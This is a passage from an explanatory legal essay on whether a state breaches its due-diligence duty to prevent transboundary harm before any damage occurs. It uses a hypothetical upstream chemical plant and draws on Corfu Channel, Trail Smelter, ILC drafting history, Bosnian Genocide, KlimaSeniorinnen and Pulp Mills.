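# Whether a state can breach a duty of due diligence before transboundary damage occurs

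## What does a duty of due diligence ask of a state?

Due diligence, in international law, is the reasonable care that a state must take to prevent harm. Lawyers judge that care by what the state knew, what means it had and how large the risk was. The duty matters most when a private person or firm causes the harm and the state's role is to license, inspect and, if necessary, stop the activity. States have argued about it since at least the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, in which the United States complained that Britain had failed in its duties as a neutral during the American Civil War. *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report* (French and Stephens, 2014) recounts that the tribunal measured the care due by the risks that a failure would create for the warring sides. The tribunal rejected Britain's argument that English constitutional law prevented the government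 from interfering with private acts.

The best-known modern duty of due diligence is the harm prevention duty. It requires states, under customary law (the law that grows from what states generally do in the belief that they must), to use all available means to prevent significant harm to other states or to areas outside any state. Few lawyers read it as a guarantee that accidents will never happen. They disagree about whether a state breaches the duty as soon as it supervises a dangerous activity badly, or only once harm has crossed the border.

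Suppose a state licenses a private chemical plant a few kilometres upstream of its border. Lawyers call this state the state of origin, because the risky activity takes place on its territory. In year 1, nobody inspects the plant. In year 2, officials learn that one of its tanks is cracked, but they do not order a repair or tell the state downstream. In year 3, either the tank bursts and its contents run down the river into the neighbouring country, or the firm, for reasons of its own, replaces the tank in time. The officials behave identically in both cases.

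### Why the state answers for its inspectors and not for the firm

The law of state responsibility determines when a state has broken international law and what follows if it has. Its main text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. That conduct can be an act or an omission. The Commission estimates that states have brought at least as many claims over omissions as over positive acts.

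A state can act only through people, so rules of attribution determine whose conduct counts as the state's. The conduct of every state organ counts, including provincial and local offices, so if a district inspectorate fails to act, the state has failed to act. Conduct that the state has instructed, directed or controlled also counts. French secret service agents were acting under orders when they blew up the ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour in July 1985, so the bombing was France's own act. The chemical firm acts on its own account, so its leaks are not acts of the state, even though the firm operates under a licence. The International Law Commission deliberately excluded such conduct, to confine responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and to recognise that private people act autonomously.

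The state may still be responsible for its own failure to act. In the Commission's example, a host state is not responsible, as such, for private individuals who seize an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. A claims commission set up by the United States and Mexico made the same distinction in the *Janes* claim of 1925. In the passage that French and Stephens quote, the killer was liable for killing an American national, and the government was liable for failing in its duty to prosecute and punish him.

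The downstream state must therefore identify an act or omission by officials and an obligation that it breached. Proof that the river was poisoned is not enough. If the tank bursts despite supervision that met the standard, the state of origin has not breached its duty to prevent harm. But the state of origin cannot plead that its own statute gave inspectors no right of entry, because Article 3 excludes domestic law as an excuse, much as the *Alabama* tribunal had done.

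The International Law Commission deliberately left the content of the obligation out of the Articles. It distinguished primary rules, which set out what states must do, from secondary rules, which govern what happens when states breach those obligations, and it confined the Articles to secondary rules. The Articles therefore contain no general requirement of intention or negligence. The primary rule in question determines whether a lack of due diligence matters and how much care is due.

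### Effort and outcome

Obligations of result are primary rules that require a state to bring about or avoid a stated outcome. An obligation of conduct requires a certain level of effort, whatever the outcome. For example, the European Court of Human Rights held in 1988, in a case about a demonstration in Austria, that states must take reasonable measures so that lawful demonstrations can proceed peacefully, but cannot guarantee that they will.

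Samuel (2022), in *The Legal Character of Due Diligence*, describes due diligence as normally a matter of means and not of result. The Commission took the same view in the Prevention Articles, its separate 2001 text on transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 3 requires the state of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at any event to minimise the risk. French and Stephens set out the commentary, in which the Commission explained that the state must make its best possible efforts but does not guarantee that no harm will occur.

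Lawyers disagree to some extent about what due diligence is. In *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), identifies at least three approaches, which treat it as a principle, as an obligation in its own right, or as a standard that attaches to some other duty. Samuel points out that a state faces no formal consequence for falling short of a non-binding standard, whereas breaching an obligation can make it internationally responsible. This matters less for the chemical plant, because the harm prevention duty is itself a binding obligation and due diligence is the standard for what it requires.

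Classifying due diligence as an obligation of conduct does not quite settle when a state breaches it. The International Law Commission thought that the distinction between obligations of conduct and result may help in working out when a breach occurred, but attached no specific consequences to it, and cited a case whose outcome did not depend on it. An Italian court had tried a man named Colozza in his absence, without actual notice to him. The European Court of Human Rights classed the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, but decided the case by asking what more Italy could have done. The two types can also combine. A rule might require only effort, yet treat poor effort as a breach only when the event that the effort should have prevented has happened. Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, on obligations to prevent a given event, is the main textual support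 for reading the harm prevention duty in that way.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

The classic statement of what a state owes its neighbours comes from the International Court of Justice in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between Corfu and Albania, in a channel that the Royal Navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked twice in 1945. Off the Bay of Saranda, in Albanian waters, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. The *Volage* came to tow her and struck another. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel, all of them recent. Britain claimed that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but it didn't have enough evidence to prove this. The Court therefore had to decide whether Albania was responsible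 for the danger even though nobody had proved who laid the mines.

The Court, the UN's principal court for disputes between states, derived Albania's duty from several general principles. Later lawyers took up one of them, every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that infringe other states' rights. This obligation requires knowledge, which the Court refused to infer from the mere fact that Albania controlled the waters. Control alone neither raised a presumption of responsibility nor shifted the burden of proof. But because exclusive control also keeps the victim away from the evidence, the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial proof, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

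The International Court of Justice concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. Albania had watched the strait closely since at least May 1946 and had fired towards passing ships. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers would have spent two to two and a half hours in the area. In January 1949 the experts ran a test at an Albanian look-out post on a moonless night, and observers on the shore both saw and heard a blacked-out motor ship go past.

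That knowledge gave Albania a duty to notify shipping and to warn the approaching squadron. The Court accepted that a general notice to all shipping might have been impossible if the mines were laid on the last possible night, but Albania could still have warned these ships. Albanian look-outs reported them at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion, and the authorities made no attempt to warn them. The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions, the damage and the deaths because of these "grave omissions". The Court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), gives the vote as eleven to five.

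UNIDIR draws two preconditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and it must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it by reasonable action. Year 2 at the chemical plant meets both, because officials know about the crack and have months to act. Year 1 is harder because officials never visit and know nothing about the tank. *Corfu Channel* gives limited guidance on such ignorance, since the Court found that Albania did know. The Commission went further in its commentary to the Prevention Articles, saying that diligence includes reasonable efforts by a state to inform itself. How much effort is reasonable depends on the standard of care.

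The Court also did not have to say when Albania's breach began, because the two governments had asked it about responsibility for explosions that had already happened. The ruling does not decide whether Albania's silence that afternoon would still have been wrongful if both destroyers had missed the mines by luck. The Court based its reasoning on Albania's omissions, however, which suggests that it would have been.

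### Loss, and wrongs without loss

Risk, harm, damage and the violation of a right are distinct. A cracked tank is a risk, and chemicals in the downstream river are harm. Damage is material or moral loss that someone has actually suffered. The waterworks' repair bill and the fishermen's lost income are material damage, while bereavement and pain are moral damage. If the state of origin fails to provide the careful supervision it owes its neighbour, it violates the neighbour's right even if the neighbour loses nothing.

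The International Law Commission rejected the view of some lawyers that a state is never responsible until another state has suffered damage. In its commentary to Article 2, it explained that the need for damage depends on the content of the primary obligation. It gave the example of a treaty whose parties promise to enact a uniform law. A party that does not enact the law is in breach, and no other party has to show a loss. In its commentary to Article 31, on reparation, the Commission distinguished wrongs that consist of causing actual harm to another state from wrongs that consist of failing to take precautions, "even if in the event no harm occurs". It mentioned fishing in a closed season, emissions above a prescribed limit and taking too much water from a river. The damage from these acts may be distant or uncertain, but states can still bind themselves immediately and unconditionally.

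This only partly helps a neighbour that wants to complain in year 2. The Commission added that one cannot determine in the abstract whether a failure to act breaches an obligation at once or only when some further event occurs. The general law therefore does not bar the neighbour's complaint, but it also does not show that the duty to prevent harm can be breached without actual harm, as the closed fishing season can.

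In *Corfu Channel* itself, the International Court of Justice found a breach that had caused no damage. In November 1946 the Royal Navy swept the mines out of Albanian waters against Albania's wishes. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, and gave a declaration to that effect as the remedy. Albania's counsel had claimed no money, because the sweep had caused no damage.

Lawyers also cite the award in *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)* (Jiménez de Aréchaga, Keith and Bredin, 1990). French agents had bombed the ship in Auckland, killing one man, and a New Zealand court sentenced two of them to ten years in prison. Both governments asked the UN Secretary-General for a binding ruling. In 1986 he required France to apologise and pay seven million dollars, and New Zealand to hand over the two agents. They were to spend three years at a French base on the Pacific island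 of Hao and could leave only if both governments agreed. France took both back to Paris early. New Zealand went to arbitration but did not claim any material damage. France answered that New Zealand had shown no damage, not even moral damage, and that a state owes no reparation without damage.

The arbitrators found that France had breached its obligations and had caused non-material damage by affronting the dignity and prestige of New Zealand and its highest authorities. The case therefore establishes only that a state can be in breach, and owe a remedy, where nobody has lost property or money. During the hearings France conceded that international law recognises moral and even "legal" damage, and the arbitrators then treated the question of whether damage is a precondition as moot. By legal damage New Zealand meant the violation of its treaty rights. In that sense, every breach of a duty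 owed to a particular state involves damage, and it makes little sense to ask whether damage is a separate requirement. The obligation was also unusually definite. It concerned two named people on a named island, and the arbitrators did not have to assess how much care France had taken.

### What these texts can settle

Judgments of the International Court of Justice and arbitral awards bind only the states that were parties to the case. The Court's advisory opinions, which it gives when an authorised UN body asks a legal question, are not binding. Governments and later courts nevertheless treat the Court's reasoning in both judgments and advisory opinions as strong evidence of what the law is, so they still apply a sentence from a case about mines in Albanian waters to disputes about rivers and factories.

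The Commission's texts are not treaties. In a resolution quoted by Tams (2002), the General Assembly took note of the Articles on State Responsibility and commended them to governments' attention. The Articles draw their authority largely from use. The arbitrators in *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)* applied a draft of them, the International Court of Justice referred to another draft in its 1997 judgment on a Danube dam project, and lawyers now accept much of the final text as customary law. The commentaries that explain the Articles have only persuasive weight. The standing of the Prevention Articles is less settled, although James Crawford, quoted by French and Stephens, called them an authoritative statement of the scope of a state's duty to prevent a risk of transboundary harm. In 2025 the Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic and appointed Penelope Ridings as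 Special Rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. According to UNIDIR, she acknowledged in her first report, of April 2026, that the legal character of due diligence remains unclear.

### Three ways to date the breach

That uncertainty allows three views of when a state breaches the harm prevention duty. The names used for them here are not established legal terms.

On the event reading, a state breaches the duty only if it fails to take due care and harm occurs. Harm alone is not enough, because even a well-supervised plant can have an accident. On the conduct reading, the state is in breach as soon as it fails to take due care, and any harm that follows adds damage to an existing breach.

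The split reading relies on a distinction between procedural and substantive obligations. A procedural obligation is a duty to take a step, such as assessing a project's effects or notifying and consulting another state. A substantive obligation concerns the protection itself, such as regulating a plant so that it does not cause significant harm. On the split reading, a state can breach a procedural obligation without any harm occurring, but it breaches a substantive one only if harm occurs. Samuel notes that some obligations straddle the two categories.

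| | Year 1: no inspection | Year 2: officials know of the crack and do nothing | Year 3: the tank bursts | Year 3: the firm replaces the tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event reading | No breach | No breach | Breach, dating from the harm | No breach at any time |
| Conduct reading | Breach, if due care called for an inspection by then | Breach | The earlier breach has now caused damage | The earlier breach still happened |
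| Split reading | No breach | Breach of the duty to notify the neighbour | Breach of the substantive obligation as well | Only the failure to notify was a breach |

The entries for year 1 are the least certain. A week without an inspector is hardly a breach on any view, so the conduct reading needs some way to determine when an omission has gone on too long. On the split reading, there would be an earlier breach, dating from the licence, if the state had licensed the plant without a required assessment of its effects across the border.

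If the tank bursts after two years of neglect, the state of origin is in breach by the end of year 3 under all three readings. The readings differ on the earlier years, and on the case where the firm replaces the tank and the downstream state loses nothing. In that case, the downstream state has no legal complaint under the event reading, even if the inspectors are no more active the following year. Under the split reading, it has a legal complaint about the state of origin's silence but not about the tank.

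## Why might a breach have to wait for the harm?

On the event reading, officials can ignore a cracked tank for years without breaching the harm prevention duty, as long as the tank holds. Although this seems to reward luck, governments have seldom accused one another of failing to prevent something that never happened. Under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, and the International Court of Justice relied on that rule in a 2007 genocide case.

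### The smelter at Trail

For years a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border into Washington State. Canada paid 350,000 dollars for damage up to the start of 1932, and a 1935 convention sent the rest of the dispute to arbitration. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded the United States another 78,000 dollars for damage up to October 1937. They issued their final decision in *Trail Smelter Arbitration* (1941).

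The United States claimed a further $34,807 for the three years to October 1940. The arbitrators considered how long each episode of gas drifting over the land had lasted, the concentration of the gas, the humidity and the season. They concluded that the United States had not proved any injury to crops, trees or anything else, and awarded nothing. They also refused to reimburse it for its scientific investigations, partly because the convention left each side to pay for its own case, and partly because the cost of finding out whether an injury exists is not damage. A downstream state that hired its own engineers because it distrusted the inspectors across the border might well be refused reimbursement too.

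The arbitrators then stated the rule that lawyers remember the case for. No state has the right to use its territory, or to let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory, if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Taken alone, that rule prohibits causing injury but does not cover carelessness that injures nobody.

But the arbitrators imposed lasting controls on the smelter even after three years without proven damage. They required instruments to record the gas and the weather, and they limited emissions. UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, describes the 1941 decision as dealing with responsibility for future harm. Supporters of the event reading have to explain these controls, and they can do so mostly from the convention. In it, the two governments asked the arbitrators to decide first whether the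 smelter had caused damage since 1932 and, only if it had, whether it should refrain from causing damage in future. The arbitrators found that it had caused damage up to 1937, so the controls rested on injury that the United States had already proved and on a mandate from both governments. The controls also created a more exact duty than the general rule, because the smelter could exceed a fixed limit without causing damage.

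### Ago's two conditions

The fullest defence of the event reading came from Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who became the Commission's Special Rapporteur on state responsibility in 1963. Pellet, in *The ILC's Articles on State Responsibility for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, speaks of an "Ago revolution", in which the Commission stopped treating material or moral damage as the source of a state's responsibility. Ago saw no contradiction between this change and the event reading. He thought that some duties concern an event, which makes the event part of the breach rather than damage required in addition to it. A state with a duty to prevent an attack, for example, has not breached it until somebody attacks.

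Roberto Ago argued that a breach has to wait for the harm in his seventh report, which appears in the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (1978). Under his draft Article 23, a state would breach an obligation to prevent a given event only if the state negligently failed to prevent it and the event then occurred.

Most of Ago's evidence came from practice. Before the 1930 codification conference at The Hague, the organisers asked governments when a state is responsible for harm that private persons do to foreigners. Austria replied that a lack of due diligence makes a state responsible only if a foreigner has suffered injury. Ago knew of no case in which a state had asked an international tribunal to condemn a failure to guard against something that had not happened. In diplomatic exchanges, too, governments complained about inadequate protection only after an attack, as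 they did over the Romanian legation in Berne in 1955, the American embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, and the Soviet embassy in Peking in 1966.

Ago recognised that the lack of cases might have practical rather than legal causes, since a state that has lost nothing has little reason to sue and a tribunal is too slow to correct a dangerous situation. He answered that governments had taken the same position in ordinary diplomacy, where a quick complaint would have been natural.

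Ago accepted in a footnote that a state might write to a host government to point out that too few police were guarding its embassy, but he did not count such a letter as a complaint about a wrongful act. The host government might well read it as a demand for protection it already owed. How one classifies these letters depends on what one already thinks the duty is, so they cannot prove Ago's point that a breach has to wait for the harm.

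He also required a causal link, so the host state was not in breach if the attackers would certainly have taken the embassy however many police had stood outside. In the chemical plant example, the state of origin could then defend itself by showing that the tank would have burst even after a proper inspection.

Ago did not extend his rule to every duty that helps to prevent harm. Some duties, he wrote, directly require a specific state action. His example was the duty not to tolerate a group that is organising on a state's territory to overthrow a neighbouring government. The host state breaches this duty if it fails to dissolve the group once it knows of the group's existence and aims, even if the group never carries out an attack. So before applying Ago's rule to the harm prevention duty, one must decide whether that duty is more like the duty to guard an embassy or the duty to break up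 an armed group.

### Reuter's ambassador

Several members of the International Law Commission were uneasy about requiring harm before a breach. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 1476th meeting* (1978), Paul Reuter of France asked whether a host state that had failed to protect an ambassador would escape responsibility because the ambassador had, by his own efforts, survived an attempt on his life unhurt. Reuter also asked whether one had to wait for a pollution disaster before holding a state responsible for neglecting precautions. Frank Njenga of Kenya thought that the underlying duty was to provide protection, and that a state breached it by not providing any.

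Juan José Calle y Calle of Peru worried about the opposite danger. He recalled a "claims industry" in which foreign governments had exaggerated minor injuries to their nationals in Latin America and forced weak states to pay for harm they could hardly have avoided. He wanted the article to say that states owed only reasonable measures, and to limit responsibility to manifest failures. This history helps to explain why a lawyer might want a firm condition before one government can accuse another of negligence. If every lapse by an inspectorate were a breach, powerful states would have many grounds to complain about how weak states are run.

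Ago replied the next day, according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1477th meeting* (1978). He saw no difficulty in the ambassador's case, because the host state's duty was to prevent the attack, and the attack had taken place. He treated the event and the damage as separate. He conceded more on pollution. States might have a duty to prevent particular discharges, which would fall under draft Article 23, but they might also have a duty to take measures such as passing legislation, which would not. He treated the *Corfu Channel* case similarly. If Albania had to warn ships, it was in breach as soon as it failed to do so, but if it had to prevent the accident, it was in breach only when the accident happened.

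Reuter had suggested a compromise. If nobody could calculate the risk in advance, he would judge the state by the damage that followed, because the duty to prevent a risk is no more apparent than the risk itself. If the state could define the risk precisely, it had to take proportionate measures, and failing to take them was itself a breach. At the chemical plant, his test would probably put the breach in year 2. Whether the state was already in breach in year 1 would depend on how well anyone could have defined the danger without investigating.

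### From draft Article 23 to Article 14(3)

The International Law Commission adopted a revised text in July 1978. Under draft Article 23, as given in the Commission's *Summary record of the 1513th meeting* (1978), a state that must prevent an event "by means of its own choice" is in breach only if the conduct it adopts does not prevent the event. A separate article, draft Article 26, covered when the breach occurred and dated it from the beginning of the event.

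In a later revision, the International Law Commission deleted draft Article 23 but kept the article on timing, which became Article 14(3) in 2001. Under Article 14(3), a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts for as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the obligation. Pellet thinks some of Ago's distinctions between types of obligation may have been too subtle to work in practice.

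The deletion is welcome to supporters of the conduct reading, who can argue that Article 14(3) only supplies a date and that the primary rule determines whether a state must cause or permit an event before it is in breach. Simma (2001), a member of the Commission, gives them some support in *The Work of the International Law Commission at Its Fifty-Third Session*. He reports that the Commission did not try in this chapter to define specifically when a breach occurs, because that depends mainly on the primary rules. The members also rejected an extra paragraph on duties that concern only the start of an event and not its continuation, because they were wary of addressing the content of those rules.

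If a duty falls under Article 14(3), its breach occurs when the event it was meant to prevent occurs. The state therefore cannot breach the duty earlier, and if the event never occurs, there is no breach. The rule on when a breach occurs thus implies a rule on whether one exists. Draft Article 23 stated that second rule expressly, and deleting it did not remove the implication. The remaining dispute is over which duties are duties "to prevent a given event".

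The Commission's commentary on Article 14(3) makes it difficult to exclude all obligations of conduct from the class of obligations to prevent an event. It describes obligations of prevention as usually "best efforts" obligations, so the Commission evidently thought that a duty could demand only effort and still be breached only when the effort failed. But the same commentary leaves it to the particular primary rule to determine whether a breach has occurred or is only threatened. Article 14(3) is therefore a reasonable starting point for the view that a breach must wait for the harm, but the content of the harm prevention duty may displace that view.

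The commentary also uses Trail Smelter as an example of a continuing breach, on the basis that Canada breached its duty for as long as the smelter emitted pollution. This is hard to reconcile with the award. The arbitrators found no damage in 1938 or 1939, although the smelter still emitted an average of about 4,230 tons of sulphur a month in the first year and 3,250 in the second. The breach continued through those years if the relevant event was the emission, but had stopped if it was injury in Washington. A supporter of the event reading therefore has to choose an event, and the choice can change the dates of the breach by years.

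The date of a breach matters because the state has a duty to end the breach while it continues, and the length of the breach affects how much reparation is due. If the tank bursts in March and leaks until June, the breach under Article 14(3) runs from March to June and does not include the two years of neglect before it. As Ago noted, the date can also decide whether a court may hear the case, because states often accept a court's jurisdiction only over facts after a certain day. Here the event reading does not always favour the negligent state. If that day fell at the start of year 3, the event reading would place the whole breach within the court's jurisdiction, while the conduct reading would require the court to separate the neglect of year 3 from earlier neglect.

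### Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued the government in Belgrade under the Genocide Convention, whose parties undertake to prevent and punish genocide. In its 2007 judgment, usually known as *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the killings to Serbia but held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent them. The authorities in Belgrade had strong influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, must have been aware of the serious risk, and did nothing.

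The Court called the duty to prevent genocide an obligation of conduct in paragraph 430, under which each state must use all the means reasonably available to it. How much that requires depends on the state's capacity to influence the people concerned, which varies with its distance from the events and its political links to those people. The Court added in paragraph 431 that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide is actually committed, and it cited Article 14(3) as a general rule. It also held there that the duty to act begins as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The Court reasoned that it would be absurd for the duty to begin only when the genocide does, since its purpose is to stop the genocide from starting.

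Both propositions can be true because a duty may begin to bind before its breach is complete. A driver must take care from the start of a journey, but in many legal systems a pedestrian can sue for negligence only after being injured. Similarly, a state that learns of a serious risk of genocide must act immediately, but if it fails to do so, it is responsible only if genocide is then committed. The duty still has legal effects in the meantime, and the Court has relied on it to make interim orders in other genocide cases.

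The Court's position is hard to reconcile with Article 12 of the Articles on State Responsibility, under which a state breaches an obligation when its conduct does not conform to what the obligation requires. If the state had to act on Monday and did nothing, its conduct on Monday did not conform. The Court could avoid this conclusion only by treating the event as part of what the obligation is about, as Ago had done. That interpretation is plausible for a duty to "prevent" a named crime, but less obviously right for a duty to use all available means.

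The Court also disagreed with Ago on causation. He would have excused a state whose efforts could not have stopped the event. The Court held that such proof is irrelevant, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded where one would have failed. It then gave Bosnia a declaration rather than financial compensation, because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that Serbia could have averted the genocide. So the genocide had to happen for Serbia to be in breach, but Serbia's inaction did not have to cause it. This weakens the case for the event condition. Waiting for the event makes sense if it must result from the state's neglect, but otherwise the event shows little about what the state did wrong.

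Two further reasons weigh against applying paragraph 431 directly to transboundary damage. First, the Court said it was not trying to lay down a general jurisprudence for every duty to prevent something. Second, the event it had in mind could occur before anyone died, since it included the other acts that the Convention prohibits, among them conspiracy, incitement and attempt. The states had specified in that treaty which preliminary acts were wrongful, but no one has drawn up a similar list for hazards such as neglected chemical tanks.

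### An event to prevent or measures to take

A state's freedom to choose how it prevents harm is a good argument for treating its duty as one to prevent an event, which it breaches only if the event occurs. A state can deal with dangerous tanks by inspecting them, requiring double walls or closing the worst plants. If a neighbour complains in year 1 about the lack of inspections, the state may reply that it is relying on another measure. In year 2 it can say that it still has time to order a repair. Until a tank bursts, the state may still prevent the harm.

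The 1997 judgment on the Danube dams gives this argument some support. Between November 1991 and October 1992, Czechoslovakia built works on its own territory that would allow it to divert the river. The Court held that Czechoslovakia committed the wrong only when it diverted the Danube, because until then it could have abandoned the works. The Commission cites the case for the distinction between a wrongful act and preparation for one. It also observes that international law seems to have no equivalent of the rule in some national systems that a party can break a contract by refusing outright to perform it before performance is due. If a state can build works to divert a river without committing a wrong, it may seem strange that leaving a tank unrepaired is wrongful.

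The analogy is imperfect, though. Czechoslovakia had a duty not to divert the water, and digging a canal did not violate it. The state of origin, by contrast, already owes its neighbour a duty of care while the tank stands cracked. That duty governs the state's inaction, which can lead to harm without any further act by the state. The state's freedom to choose its means also does not allow it to choose none. A government can exercise its discretion by relying on double walls, but not by letting its officials file away the report of the crack.

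The wording of the duty is compatible with both interpretations. Article 3 of the Prevention Articles requires a state to "take all appropriate measures", but the treaty rule on embassies also requires the host state to take all appropriate steps, and Ago used that rule as his main example of a duty to prevent an event. More depends on what the neighbour is entitled to. If it is entitled only to be free of significant harm, it has had that in every year that the tank holds, but if it is entitled to careful supervision of the risk, it has been denied that since year 1 or year 2.

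### Equal carelessness, different luck

Suppose the two endings of year 3 happen in two states that have been equally careless until then. On the event reading, only the state whose tank bursts has breached the duty. Philosophers call such cases moral luck. In Thomas Nagel's example, a drunk driver swerves on to the pavement, and we blame him far more if a pedestrian happens to be there.

The example shows why the event reading is uncomfortable, but does not refute it. State responsibility concerns what one state owes another after a wrong, not how much blame a state deserves. The lucky state's neighbour has a clean river and nothing to repair. Legal systems also routinely give weight to outcomes. They punish a completed crime more heavily than an attempt and award damages only to people who have suffered loss.

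Outcomes can matter, however, without deciding whether there was a breach. On the conduct reading, both careless states have breached their duty, but only the one whose tank burst has to pay for a poisoned river. Luck affects only how much each state owes. On the event reading, luck also determines whether a careless state is in breach at all. That reading also treats luck unevenly, because a careful state whose tank bursts is judged by its conduct, while a careless state whose tank holds is judged by the outcome, so neither is in breach.

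If a breach requires damage, the rarer accidents are, the more careless states escape responsibility. If a neglected tank had a one-in-twenty chance of bursting before its replacement, then on average nineteen out of twenty equally careless states would never breach the duty. Their neighbours would have no breach to invoke, even though the duty is meant to make states take precautions. This doesn't prove that states accepted a different rule, but it is a reason to want clear evidence before concluding that they made breach depend on damage.

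### A gap in Swiss law

Human rights courts have found breaches in the way a state regulates a danger. Chong (2022) gives the example of *Tătar v. Romania* in *The Positive Obligation to Prevent Climate Harm*. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach because Romania had failed to take measures against a public health hazard from a gold mine that used cyanide. A spill had already happened, but the Court made this finding even though the applicants could not prove that cyanide had worsened the son's asthma.

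In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*, which concerned a whole system of regulation. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposes older people to dangerous heat. The Court found a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Sharma (2024) classes the duty as one of conduct and explains that states must adopt and apply rules to limit the effects of climate change, set targets and keep them up to date, and act in good time and consistently. They should aim for net neutrality in greenhouse gas emissions within about three decades.

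The Swiss authorities had not quantified the country's remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and the law lacked adequate rules for the years from 2025 to 2030. Switzerland had also missed its earlier target of cutting emissions by 20 per cent by 2020. The Court could identify these failures from the legislation and the emissions record, without waiting until 2030 to see how warm the summers became.

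The applicants nevertheless had to show some connection with harm, and the test depended on who was applying. An individual had to show intense exposure to the adverse effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection. None of the four women met that test. The association had to be a lawfully established and representative body that defended people whose lives, health or quality of life faced specific threats or adverse effects from climate change. It did not have to prove that any member would have met the test for individuals. On causation, it was enough that the measures Switzerland failed to take could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or reducing the harm. The Court did not ask whether the harm would have occurred but for those failures.

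Heatwaves were already killing older people in this case, so it is not an example of breach without harm. The duty also comes from a treaty that protects people within a state's jurisdiction, whereas the harm prevention duty is owed to other states, and the International Court of Justice considered that duty's application to the climate separately in its 2025 opinion. But the judgment shows that a court can assess a protective system without first tracing a particular injury to it. Ago had allowed for this in 1978, when he accepted that a state may have a duty to legislate against pollution as well as a duty to prevent a discharge. A neighbouring state could rely on that concession if the state of origin has no law on chemical storage at all. But if the law is sound and one district office ignores a cracked tank, the neighbour would need to show that the duty also covers day-to-day supervision.

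## What did the Pulp Mills judgment decide about procedural and substantive breaches?

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice considered how a state should supervise a private factory. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on their shared river without consulting it, and had then failed to protect the water. The Court held that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but not its substantive ones. That outcome fits the split reading, which requires harm only for a substantive breach. Whether the reasoning also fits depends on why Argentina's substantive claim failed.

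### Two mills on a shared river

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. The two countries' treaty on its use, known as the 1975 Statute, set up a joint river commission. McIntyre (2011), in *The Pulp Mills Case between Argentina and Uruguay*, describes the treaty as containing both general substantive rules for protecting the river and procedural requirements for notifying certain projects.

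Articles 7 to 12 set out the procedure. A state that plans works liable to affect navigation, the river's regime or the quality of its water must first inform the river commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If the commission thinks it might, or cannot decide, the planning state must notify its neighbour through the commission and supply enough technical data for the neighbour to assess the probable effects. The neighbour has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two states have another 180 days to negotiate, after which either may go to the Court.

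The Spanish company ENCE planned the first mill, near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos. In July 2002 its promoters gave Uruguay's environment directorate an assessment of the mill's effects. The river commission asked Uruguay for a copy in October 2002 and again in April 2003, but received only a summary written for the public. It asked for more information in August and September. Uruguay issued the initial environmental authorisation on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the assessment on 27 October.

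The Finnish company Botnia planned the second mill a few kilometres downstream. Uruguay authorised it on 14 February 2005, allowed site clearance in April and a port in July, and passed the file to Argentina between August 2005 and January 2006. ENCE gave up its site in September 2006. The Botnia mill began operating on 9 November 2007, while the case was before the Court.

### In breach before the first discharge

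The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay should have informed the river commission before it issued the authorisations, and should have notified Argentina before it decided that the mills were environmentally acceptable. The Court held that the duty to inform rests on the state, and rejected Uruguay's argument that the companies had already told the commission about their plans. Uruguay also could not rely on having followed its own legislation, or on a March 2004 understanding between the two foreign ministers, because it had never supplied the information it promised in that understanding.

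Uruguay also breached its duty to negotiate. From August 2005 to January 2006, a joint technical group held talks about the mills while Uruguay authorised a chimney and concrete foundations at the Botnia site. The Court held that a state may neither authorise nor carry out disputed works while the procedure is under way, because negotiations would then have no purpose. This restriction ended on 3 February 2006, when both governments had concluded that the talks had failed, and Uruguay could then build at its own risk. *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood* (Greenwood, 2010) found no procedural violation beyond the failure to comply with Article 7.

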